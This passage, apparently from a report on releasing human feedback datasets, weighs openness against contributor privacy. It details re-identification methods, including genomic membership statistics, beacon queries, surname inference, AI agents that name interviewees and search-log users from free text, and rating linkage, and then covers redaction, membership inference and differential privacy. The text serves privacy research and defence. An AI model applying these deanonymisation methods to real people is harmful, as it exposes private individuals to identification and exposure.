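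They also found that voters on LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples produced a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance. Many of the voters presumably meant what they chose, so the researchers were overruling them, perhaps rightly, rather than removing noise. Because the votes are public, others can see which ones were overruled and object.

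### The case for releasing each person's labels

Suppose contributors choose between a short answer and a long one on many subjects, and 70% of choices go to the long answer. Perhaps everyone prefers long answers but picks the short one by mistake 30% of the time. Or perhaps 70% of people always want long answers and 30% always want short ones. If each comparison has one label and no annotator ID, the file looks the same in both cases. With IDs, a researcher can check whether two choices by the same person match. They match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 if the short choices are mistakes, and every time if people have fixed tastes.

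Careless labels can be dealt with by cleaning the data. If the labels instead reflect annotators' fixed tastes, the remedy is a model that adapts to its user, and cleaning would delete the evidence that such a model is needed. HH has no annotator IDs, so outsiders cannot run this test on it or check whether the comparisons that Yeh and Li removed came mostly from a few people with unusual tastes.

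IDs do not resolve every case, since someone who misread the instructions would also choose consistently. It helps to have several people label the same item. HH and PRISM have one contributor per message, but in Community Alignment at least ten people labeled the answers to each of 2,582 messages. Researchers can use this overlap to measure how divided people are over a set of answers, and use the IDs to check whether the same people take the same side on other messages. Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment's IDs to estimate how much each contributor cared about particular features, which improved their predictions of that person's choices.

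Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz argued for publishing individual labels before ChatGPT was released, in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021). They describe four levels of detail. A dataset can give one majority label per item, the share of people who chose each label, each person's labels under an anonymous code, or those labels with demographic details added. They also examined what majority labels had hidden in three datasets of hate speech, sentiment and emotion judgments. Agreement with the majority was very low (a score below 0.3) for 27 of the 82 annotators who labeled disgust and about a third of the 1,481 who labeled sentiment.

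The sentiment data also included demographic details. White annotators' agreement with the majority averaged 0.42 and Black annotators' averaged 0.37, while differences by gender and political leaning were not statistically significant. The racial gap matters for fairness, but it is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). The results therefore make a stronger case for releasing individual labels than for releasing demographic details.

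Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's labels, an account of how the annotators were recruited, and their demographic details where this can be done responsibly. Researchers can compute the majority label from individual labels but can't recover the individual labels from the majority. However, releasing individual labels makes the annotators easier to identify.

### What restricted access has cost

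*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams 2012) estimates that Celera's restrictions on its gene data reduced later research by 20–30%, which is still the best measurement of how much research is lost when data is closed. The paper studied 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced before the public project did. Until the public project sequenced them too, in 2002 or 2003, anyone who wanted to build a product on one of these genes needed a licence from Celera. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, 3% of the Celera genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

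Those gaps may exaggerate the harm, because the public project had deliberately targeted genes of known medical importance first. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after Celera's restrictions ended, and compared the Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it became public, so the two groups were reasonably comparable. Her individual estimates vary more than the range of 20–30% suggests. The before-and-after comparison gives 45% fewer papers a year under the restrictions, but only a 22% lower chance that scientists had linked the gene to a trait. The genes that became public in 2003 stayed about a year behind the 2002 genes in such links for the rest of the decade.

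One scientist told Williams that, even with Celera's exemption for non-commercial research, she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Vague terms can deter people whom the owner means to let use the data, and opening a feedback dataset only for "research" could easily have the same effect.

The 20–30% figure should not be applied to feedback data. Williams acknowledges that some researchers may have switched from Celera's genes to others, in which case less research was lost overall. Switching is probably easier with feedback, since one collection of chatbot conversations can often replace another, but checking a published result requires the original data. Williams also did not measure whether Celera would have sequenced anything without the prospect of selling it, and a company that had to publish its preference labels might likewise collect fewer.

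For feedback data, the closest evidence concerns unequal access. On LMArena's site, formerly called Chatbot Arena, anyone can send a message to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into an influential ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated each company's share of the site's data between January 2024 and April 2025 from how often its models appeared. It estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Companies that ran their own models for the site saw every message users sent to those models. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to rely on public releases or request 20% of the data involving their models.

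To test the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from the Arena. An AI judge compared each version with a Llama model of similar size on 500 hard questions from Arena users. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. So the Arena data mostly improved the model's performance on the Arena, which is still valuable to a company that wants a high ranking.

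The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, a company with models in the ranking. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators dispute some of the findings, including a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so most of this dispute is about which models count as open. The shares for OpenAI and Google are unchanged in the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

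Outsiders could audit the Arena because its operators had published a great deal, including the results of about 1.9 million votes. But one important finding rests on private data. Singh and colleagues used 197,217 conversations that reached Cohere through the site to calculate that 7.3% of the messages from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. A company with plenty of recent messages could therefore see some of the next month's test messages in advance. Researchers cannot check the 7.3% figure against the public files, because LMArena removed duplicates before releasing the data.

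### Whether gated data would be enough

Controlled access does not rule out replication. Researchers published hundreds of papers from dbGaP's controlled data, and some of the questions raised about PRISM would still have been raised if access had required an application. But someone replicating a result may be trying to prove the data's owner wrong. Gated access would support that work only if critics and competitors could get the data as easily as friends, and could publish without the owner's permission. A company can hardly be trusted to make these access decisions alone when applicants may want to audit it.

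Whoever maintains the dataset would also have to preserve each version used in a publication. This conflicts with letting contributors withdraw their data, since rerunning an analysis on fewer records will give slightly different results. A public note of how many records were removed, and when, would at least explain the difference.

Unlike most genetic studies, feedback research also requires users to train models on the data. A trained model can sometimes repeat passages from its training text, so a platform that exports only summary results would have to keep the model inside. Researchers could still test it there if the platform gave them enough computing power and let them bring in their own test questions.

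Access restrictions would most hinder comparisons across datasets. Yeh and Li used four datasets, and Movva and colleagues used seven. If seven owners each approved 90% of applications, independently of one another, a team would get all seven datasets less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and would also face delays. If each owner also kept its data on a separate platform, a team with every approval still could not combine the datasets.

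Not every field needs the same protection, though, and several of these studies used very few.

| Study | What it needed |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, on varied answers | Messages and answers |
| Clifford and colleagues, on written principles | Answers and choices |
| Yeh and Li, on cleaning | Messages, answers and choices |
| Movva and colleagues, on individual tastes | Messages, answers, choices and annotator IDs |
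| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, on what people want | Written survey answers, profiles and conversations |

An owner could publish messages, answers and choices openly and require an application for IDs, profiles and survey text. Researchers could then do the studies of varied answers, written principles and cleaning without approval, but would need it for the work on individual tastes and stated values. The open part would still carry some risk, because people put private facts into their messages, as in the invented record about Dana.

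## How contributors can be re-identified

Re-identification means linking a record stripped of names to the person it came from. Most of what geneticists know about it comes from researchers who tested whether they could re-identify people in published data. Some looked for a known person in a dataset, while others tried to find the name behind an anonymous record. Feedback data is vulnerable to both approaches, though not equally.

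### Finding one person in an average

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) describes a method, designed partly for crime scenes, for telling whether one person's DNA is present in a sample from many people. The same arithmetic works on a table of averages from a medical study, so it can reveal whether a person's DNA was included in the study. NIH withdrew its summary statistics in 2008 because of this method.

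The attacker needs three figures for each genetic variant. Y is the share of the target's two copies that carry the variant, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. M is the share among everyone in the study, which the researchers have published. Pop is the share in a reference group of similar ancestry. The attacker then computes

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

This is the target's distance from the reference group minus her distance from the study. If she took part, her own DNA has pulled M slightly towards Y, so D tends to be a little above zero. If she did not, the positive and negative values should roughly cancel out. The figures for these four variants are invented:

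| Variant | Y | Pop | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.60 − 0.59 = 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02 |

The mean of D is 0.01. To judge whether that could be luck, the attacker divides the mean by its standard error:

T = mean of D / (standard deviation of D / √number of variants)

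The standard deviation here is about 0.014, which makes T about 1.4. Luck could easily produce that, so four variants prove nothing.

The method becomes powerful when there are many variants. In a study of 1,000 people, one participant shifts each frequency by at most 0.001. Suppose the mean of D is only 0.0003 and its standard deviation is 0.01. With 100 variants T is 0.3, but with 50,000 it is 6.7, which luck would almost never produce. (This treats the variants as independent. Neighbouring variants often travel together, so a real attacker would learn somewhat less from each.)

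Homer and colleagues simulated DNA mixtures using the records of 1,423 people. Between 10,000 and 50,000 variants were enough to detect someone who supplied from 10% to 0.1% of the DNA. They also mixed real DNA in the laboratory. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they detected every member and had no false positives, even when each target supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, the parents and children of those present also scored well above strangers, so an attacker could sometimes use a relative's DNA instead of the target's.

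The attacker needs the target's DNA profile and a well-matched reference group. A mismatch in ancestry can push D away from zero for people who were never in the study.

### Asking a database yes-or-no questions

Geneticists later tried releasing even less data through beacons, which are web servers that answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether any genome in a database has a given letter at a given position. *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (Shringarpure and Bustamante, 2015) showed that enough of these answers can still reveal that a person is in the database.

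The attacker asks about variants that the target is known to carry. If the target is in the database, every answer should be "yes", apart from sequencing errors. If not, some answers should be "no". A "yes" reveals more when the variant is rarer. A beacon with 1,000 people holds 2,000 copies of each stretch of DNA. A variant found on one copy in 1,000 is missing from all of them with probability 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.14, so the answer would probably be "yes" even without the target. For a variant found on one copy in 10,000, the probability of a "yes" without the target falls to about 0.18. Three such answers in a row would happen by chance only about 6 times in 1,000.

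Shringarpure and Bustamante designed a test that works without data on how common each variant is. In simulations, 5,000 questions were enough to detect someone in a beacon of 1,000 people. Asking about 250 variants was enough for a beacon they built from 65 Europeans. They also used 1,000 questions to find a volunteer's genome in a beacon already in use. According to *The Portuguese Beacon*, Raisaro and colleagues later made the attack more efficient by asking about the rarest variants first.

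As with summary statistics, the attacker must already have genome data from the target or a close relative. *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* argues that obtaining this data was a worse breach of privacy than the attack itself, though the attacker could still learn something new if being in the database implied a trait such as HIV status.

### From an anonymous genome to a name

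In *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*, Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues (2013) started with anonymous genomes and tried to find the names of the people they came from. Sons inherit their father's Y chromosome and, in most societies, his surname. Amateur genealogists post their Y-chromosome results and surnames on free websites to find distant relatives. The researchers searched two of these databases, which held about 135,000 records.

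They first tried the search on 911 people whose surnames they knew. From the results they estimated that a cautious attacker would recover the right surname for about 12% of white American men, a wrong one for 5%, and none for the remaining 83%. The estimate applies mainly to the middle and upper classes, who use genealogy services most.

A surname alone seldom identifies anyone, but it can help do so when combined with other details. A man's year of birth and state typically match at least 60,000 American men. Adding his surname typically cuts the list to 12, few enough for an attacker to investigate one by one.

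The researchers then chose ten anonymous genomes from families in Utah and fully identified the donors of five. They used obituaries and online family trees to trace these men's relatives, and so exposed nearly 50 people in three families, including women. Identifying each family took one person three to seven hours. In one case the surname came from a record posted by someone in the line of a second cousin once removed. The choice of sample made success more likely, since the researchers had picked the ten most complete of 32 genomes, and interest in genealogy is unusually strong among Utah's Mormon families. When they tried three men who had published their genomes under their own names, they recovered the surname of only one, the geneticist Craig Venter.

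NIH moved the Utah donors' ages from a public website to a secure location after the ages had helped confirm the matches. Many details in a feedback dataset look as harmless as age but could also help identify contributors.

### How AI agents find names in free text

A description of someone's work can narrow a search as effectively as a surname. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. The transcripts resemble value elicitation data because people explain at length how they use AI and what they think of it.

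Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the 125 interviews with scientists. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final output. A language model picked out 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can search the web and take several steps by itself, then looked for publications that fitted each description. It reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li checked these by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

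Some of the six matches were dissertations, which have only one author, while a match to a paper with several authors leaves several candidates. Being identified could harm the scientists, because some had criticised colleagues or admitted to weak technical skills, and some had described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Li expects more of the scientists to become identifiable as their unfinished projects appear in print. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts.

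Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a different agent on 33 of the interviews Li used. The agent named 11 scientists, and the researchers judged 9 of the 11 names correct, a precision of 82%. Neither they nor Li had a list of the real participants, so both results depend on human judgement of how well the interview details fit the person named.

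To get a firmer measurement, Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose names they already knew because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked the agent to identify the person. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

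The researchers caution that these people were much easier to identify than most users of anonymous accounts. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide and probably writes more freely about work. The 67% therefore shows how well an agent can identify people who write openly about themselves, but it is weak evidence about the average contributor to a feedback dataset.

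The 90% precision may not carry over either. Lermen and colleagues argue that an agent should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary accounts than about these. Suppose they are right, and the agent again names the wrong person for 25 of every 338 targets. If it found only a tenth as many of the right people, because most people leave fewer clues, it would name about 23 correctly, and more than half of its names would be wrong. That would protect contributors somewhat, but strangers would be blamed for other people's remarks.

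Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rate is lower than among the scientists, probably because most other professionals do not publish descriptions of their projects. Wen and Li also generated 822 synthetic interviews, each based on a real person who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to a web page, so they knew every correct answer. The five best set-ups identified between 47% and 48% of the people. Three models identified between 15% and 28% from their training alone, without searching the web.

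Wen and Li also asked each model how confident it was. For six of the set-ups that could search the web, 18–45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89–97% of high-confidence names. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them. For ordinary contributors, 3.4% is a more realistic starting point than 48%, although it counts only the matches that the researchers could verify. The 48% figure applies to people with a public presence, and any large feedback dataset will include some of them.

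A good private investigator would have noticed every clue these agents used, but the agents cost less. Few people would have paid an investigator to try to identify 1,500 strangers in case some had said something interesting. At Li's price, trying to re-identify each of PRISM's 1,500 contributors would cost less than $750 in total.

### What people tell chatbots

The interviews are unusual because the interviewer asked for details. Ordinary chat logs are less focused, but they can contain hundreds of messages from one person. The nearest precedent is the set of web searches that the internet company AOL published in 2006, with a number in place of each user's name. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 40 of these search histories. They excluded people who had searched for their own names, then chose histories with repeated searches about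 the same places, jobs or interests. In 10 of the 40 cases, the agent proposed a name that the researchers could corroborate.

One person's searches pointed to a specialised profession, some local institutions and a few particular venues. Each clue fitted many people, but only one person in the public records fitted all of them. An attacker who has the name can connect it to every other search in the history, including any about illness, debt or a family crisis. WildChat's hashed IP addresses similarly link separate conversations, so an employer mentioned in one chat could help identify a user who mentioned an illness in another.

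*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people had disclosed in a sample of 5,000 English WildChat conversations, with at most one per hashed IP address. WildChat's creators had already run software to remove personal details, but a second program still flagged some in more than 70% of users' queries. In almost 15%, a language model also found other sensitive subjects, such as drug use or sexual preferences, which programs that look for names and numbers tend to miss. The second program flagged personal details in routine tasks too, including 48% of translation requests, where users may simply have pasted in a letter or a form.

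The 70% is easy to misread because names of people and organisations made up most of the total, and many of WildChat's users were asking for stories. A name in a story may belong to an invented character, a television character or the user's neighbour, and neither the software nor a human reader can always tell which. The software's flags were more reliable for rarer kinds of detail. When Mireshghallah and colleagues checked the flagged email and street addresses, they found that almost all were correctly labelled and many belonged to real people. They also found a real passport number.

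Software that detects personal details can raise many false alarms. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, ran such software on ShareGPT, a collection of about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users shared through a browser extension, often without expecting the public to see them. The software flagged about 30,000 conversations. The researchers read 200 of these, deliberately including many with a high density of alarms, and found real personal details in only 106. Celebrities' names and placeholders such as 123-456-7890 had triggered false alarms.

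If the same proportion held for all 30,000, fewer than a third of ShareGPT's conversations would contain real personal details. The two studies used different software and data, so this correction does not apply exactly to WildChat, but the true figure there is probably also well below 70%. WildChat has more than a million conversations, so a very large number would still contain real personal details.

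Reading the conversations also revealed clues that no list of identifiers covers. One user, apparently a primary school teacher, asked for a lesson plan and gave the year group, the subject, the school and its district. Zhang, Yao and colleagues note that this might be enough to identify the teacher. Another user pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions that included the name, phone number and email address of the employee handling the complaint. Like Dana in the invented record, that employee had no part in deciding to share anything.

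### Demographic profiles

A profile can identify someone even if the text contains no identifying details. Byrd and colleagues describe measuring this risk as one divided by the number of people who share the same profile values. If 200 people fit a description, an attacker who picks one of them has a 1 in 200 chance of being right.

The risk of re-identification depends on which group the attacker has to search. The contributor with the sister called Dana was a woman in the UK aged between 45 and 54. Several million women fit that description, so her profile is almost useless to a stranger. A colleague who knows that she took part needs to search only the dataset. If 50 contributors share her country, age band and gender, the risk is 1 in 50, and her remark about a boss who cut her shifts would probably identify her. Knowing that someone is in a dataset can therefore help an attacker more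 than several extra columns of data.

Other profiles could be re-identified even by a stranger. The invented PRISM contributor was a 38-year-old widow, born in Malawi and living in Estonia. There may be only one such person, in which case the risk is 1. More precise details also single out people with less unusual profiles. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that a postcode, a full date of birth and a gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. A country and an age band narrow the group much less, but each additional column narrows it further.

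The risk of re-identification is greatest for the people researchers make a special effort to recruit. PRISM averages only 20 contributors per country of birth, and some countries must have supplied far fewer. Recruiting from a single large country would have protected each contributor better, but the dataset would have been much less useful for learning what people around the world want from AI.

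### Labels without any text

If a developer releases only contributors' choices, each with an annotator ID, and leaves out their messages, reasons and profiles, an attacker would have to identify someone from their preferences alone. Research on film ratings shows that this is possible. In 2006 Netflix published ratings without subscribers' names, and researchers later linked some of them to public reviews on another website.

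Ko and colleagues repeated this attack with AI agents. They drew 1,000 Netflix subscribers at random. For each one, they gave the agent a few of that person's ratings, with some scores moved by one star and the dates shifted by up to three weeks, and asked it to pick the right subscriber from the 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time with two ratings and 99% with eight. The original method, which specialists had tuned by hand, succeeded 56–60% of the time with two ratings and did about as well as GPT-5 with eight.

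Preference labels give an attacker less information than film ratings do. Subscribers choose which films to watch, so an obscure film narrows the search even without its score. In a feedback dataset, the collector often decides which answers a contributor sees, so only the choice between them carries information. The clues in the film-rating experiment were also altered copies of ratings already in the file. Lermen and colleagues ran a harder test on film discussions on Reddit, trying to match each user's posts in a general forum with the same user's posts in specialist ones. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

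A hypothetical calculation can help estimate how many preference labels an attacker might need to identify a contributor. Information theory measures identifying information in bits, and each bit halves the list of candidates. The Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 contributors, so singling out one of them takes about 11.8 bits (log₂ 3,603).

Suppose an attacker has a list of a known person's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose also that the person, shown the same pair twice, makes the same choice 85% of the time, and that a stranger matches that choice 60% of the time. Both percentages are invented, but the second is plausible because Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

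The attacker compares the list with the labels under one annotator ID. Each match multiplies the odds that the ID belongs to the target by 0.85/0.60, or 1.42. Each mismatch multiplies them by 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. If the ID really is the target's, the average gain per comparison is

0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.60) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.40) ≈ 0.21 bits

At that rate, about 55 shared comparisons supply the 11.8 bits, making the odds that the ID is the target's roughly even. The attacker would need about 86 shared comparisons to reach odds of 99 to 1. The odds also depend on chance, because one extra mismatch in place of a match cuts them nearly fourfold.

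The result is very sensitive to how unusual the target is:

| How often a stranger makes the target's choice | Bits per comparison | Comparisons for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.04 | 275 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 55 |
| 40% | 0.62 | 19 |

Contributors who usually agree with the majority are hard to re-identify, but those who often disagree are easier to identify, and their labels are also the ones researchers most want to keep. The calculation overstates how much an attacker can learn because it treats every comparison as independent. If a contributor always prefers the shorter answer, the twentieth comparison showing this adds almost no information to the first nineteen.

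The attacker's greatest obstacle is getting a list of labels that the same person gave to the same items. A person's genome is the same in every database, so a profile from an ancestry service can be compared with any study, but a preference label exists only if someone asked the person to judge that pair of answers. Contributors to Community Alignment made about 65 comparisons each on average, so a list of 55 labels would cover most of a typical record. The most likely holder of such a list is a company or crowdwork platform that gave the same worker the same items for another project. It would probably know the worker's name already, but it could still learn something new from the match, such as the reasons the worker had given someone else for their choices.

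No published attack appears to have identified a contributor from preference labels alone. The Netflix experiments come closest, but they used richer data. An attacker might one day be able to match a person across two datasets with no items in common, by learning the person's general tastes from one set of labels and recognising them in the other. Researchers already train models to imitate individual annotators for legitimate reasons. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which describes one such project, warns that a person's repeated behaviour may reflect sensitive demographic, cultural or ideological patterns. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) reports that when annotators are grouped by how they label, the groups differ in their most common demographic features. Labels might therefore reveal something about a contributor's background even if they can't be used to identify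 the contributor.

Researchers disagree about how cautious to be with annotator IDs. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) treats collecting IDs as a possible privacy concern for sensitive tasks, and predicts people's ratings from survey answers instead. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual medical labels under random IDs usually carries little risk, because an attacker would need a lot of prior knowledge and effort to identify an annotator. Medical annotators are mostly professionals, and their labels describe a patient's scan rather than their own opinions.

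The medical argument also seems right for bare preference labels, at least for now. It fails once the same ID links those labels to written reasons, conversations or a profile, because an attacker can then ignore the labels and look for the most revealing remark, such as contributor 0412's comment about her diagnosis and her boss.

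## Redaction, aggregation and added noise

The owner of a feedback dataset can make it safer to publish by deleting personal details from the text, merging contributors into groups, or adding random errors to the labels. Each method also makes the data unsuitable for some kinds of research.

### Deleting or rewriting personal details

Most early automatic redaction systems combined named-entity recognition (a model that marks which words name a person, place or organisation) with hand-written rules and lists of known names, according to *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026). A rule can catch any text in the format of an email address or phone number. The system then replaces each match with a placeholder such as "[NAME]". *RedactionBench* (2026) notes that this method needs so little computing power that it can run on a contributor's own device,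 before the text leaves it.

In the invented message about Dana, such a program would remove her name and probably the town of Ludlow, but her illness and bakery job could still identify her. If the owner also deletes the illness and the job, the two pieces of advice that the contributor compared no longer make sense.

Counting missed names would not reveal this failure. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested whether redacted text still allowed re-identification, and found that a commercial Microsoft Azure tool failed to protect 74% of the information in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. These questions contain a lot of clinical detail, so the figure for ordinary chats may be lower. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) warns that even if nobody can identify the writer by name, a program can infer sensitive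 facts about the writer's background and behaviour.

A language model can do better because it reads the whole message. It might notice that a bakery in a small town could identify someone and write "a shop" instead, or give Dana a different name. But *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found that a single rewrite and Presidio, a widely used detector, both offer limited protection against AI agents that try to identify the writer. The paper's proposed method, AURA, combines rewriting with tests of whether an attacker could still identify the person. AURA kept 72–76% of the text's usefulness, estimated from how many facts survived, and the agents made between 0 and 7 identifications in 53 cases. These results are good but don't guarantee protection against a better agent. *RedacBench* (2026) reports that even leading models struggle to redact everything while keeping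 a text useful, and advises against relying on them in medicine, law or finance without close human checking.

Studies differ on how much redaction reduces the usefulness of text. *Redakto* (2026) tested its own redaction tool and found that redacted legal and medical texts worked about as well as the originals on the tasks it tried. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small model answered both the original and the redacted version of 50 messages containing personal details, and a judge model preferred the answer to the original 78% of the time. A different judge preferred it 75% of the time on 20 messages. The samples are small, but both findings could be right, because a legal document may mean much the same without its names, while a good answer to a personal question often depends on the details.

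In preference data, redaction can also remove the detail that explains the label. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) reproduces an item from Anthropic's HH dataset in which a user asks for a named executive's phone number. The chosen answer says the information is unavailable, and the rejected answer supplies a number. If the owner blanks out the number, a model trained on the pair learns to avoid a placeholder. Rewriting both answers would be no better, because the contributor never judged the new versions.

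### Merging contributors into groups

Removing annotator IDs achieves little if the dataset keeps detailed profiles. *When the Majority is Wrong* used a dataset of toxicity ratings that had no IDs but included each annotator's demographics and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so the researchers used each set as an ID.

The profiles therefore need coarsening too. The invented PRISM contributor, a 38-year-old widow born in Malawi and living in Estonia, might become a woman aged 35–44, born in Africa and living in Europe. Under a common rule called k-anonymity, the owner merges categories until at least k people share each profile. The chance of identifying someone from the profile alone is then at most 1 in k. The rule does not cover free text, and merging categories removes the country-level detail that PRISM's creators took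 trouble to collect.

Replacing exact demographic categories with broader ones may lose less useful information than it seems when a group is tiny. Prabhakaran and colleagues excluded every group with fewer than 50 annotators from their analysis, which left out two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders and one person with a non-binary gender identity. Publishing these people's exact categories made them easier to identify without helping that analysis, although another researcher could have pooled them with similar people from other datasets.

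The owner could go further and publish only group results, but comparing two versions of the same result can reveal one person's choice. Suppose 12 of 20 contributors from a country prefer answer A, and the figure changes to 11 of 19 after one of them withdraws. Anyone who knows who withdrew can tell that she preferred answer A.

Group membership also explains only part of why people disagree. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, adding demographics and survey answers reduced the average error in predicting a person's rating from 0.88 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 5,002 annotators from the same data and started with a model already trained on each person's own labels. Adding gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions, and the real groups did no better than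 randomly shuffled ones. So group details can partly replace individual labels, but they seem to add little once those labels are available. All the annotators were American, and group differences might matter more across countries.

Publishing the share of people who chose each label is a reasonable compromise for some purposes. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* scored medical image software in two ways, against the majority label and against the share of experts who chose that label. The majority label is the same whether the vote was 6 to 4 or unanimous. Using the shares often changed which software ranked best, and one method for finding label errors fell from second place to near the bottom. Shares show which items divide people, but not whether the same people dissent each time.

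### Publishing a model instead of the labels

An owner might keep the labels private and release a reward model trained on them. Other developers could then use it to score answers but could not check the labels for mistakes. The model may also leak some of its training data.

A membership inference attack tests whether a model's training data included a particular record. It works because models usually fit the examples they trained on slightly better than new ones. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed such an attack for preference data. The attacker needs the message, both answers, and a reference model, such as the chatbot from before preference training. For each answer, the attacker computes

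ratio = probability under the trained chatbot / probability under the reference model

and subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the chosen answer's. Suppose training made the chosen answer three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The difference is 2.5. For a similar pair that the chatbot never saw, the ratios might be 1.3 and 0.9, a difference of only 0.4. A large difference suggests that the pair was in the training data.

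Feng and colleagues measured success as the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model.

| Chatbot and data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, answers from Stack Exchange | 0.93 | 0.52 |
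| GPT-2, film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The film-review task was easy, since the preferred answer was always the more positive one. Mistral-7B learned to tell the answers apart with over 90% accuracy in the first fifth of a pass through the data, so memorising individual pairs would have added little.

PPO leaks less because the chatbot trains on its own answers and learns only from the reward model's scores. The reward model may still be unsafe to publish, because it trains on the pairs and Feng and colleagues attacked only the finished chatbots. The attack scores they report also average over cautious and careless attackers, so we cannot tell from the 0.93 how many records someone could identify with near certainty.

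### Adding noise to each label

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what an owner releases. In its basic form, it compares two datasets that differ in a single record. A method satisfies the definition if, for every possible output,

P(output from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(output from the other)

whichever dataset comes first. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72. An attacker who began with no idea whether a contributor preferred A or B could then become at most 73% sure. Some methods also allow a very small probability, δ, of exceeding the limit.

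Randomised response is the simplest method for a label with two possible values. Before publication, a program flips the label with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, q is 0.27. Someone who preferred A is therefore about 2.7 times (0.73/0.27) as likely to have a published "A" as someone who preferred B, which equals the limit.

The flips pull every average towards 50%, but researchers can correct for this because they know q. If the true share who prefer A is p, the expected published share is

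r = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

and rearranging gives

p = (r − q) / (1 − 2q)

Suppose 70% of contributors prefer A. About 59.2% of the published labels will be A, and the correction gives (0.592 − 0.269) / 0.462 = 0.70. With 1,000 labels, the added noise raises the standard error from 1.4 percentage points to 3.4, so a researcher would need more than five times as many labels to get the original precision back.

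### Protecting a person instead of a label

The guarantee just described covers one label. The median contributor to Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, and under simple composition the budgets add up. If each comparison yields one label with a budget of 1, her total is 67. The limit on what the release could reveal about her is then a factor of e^67, a 30-digit number that is too large to be a useful limit in practice.

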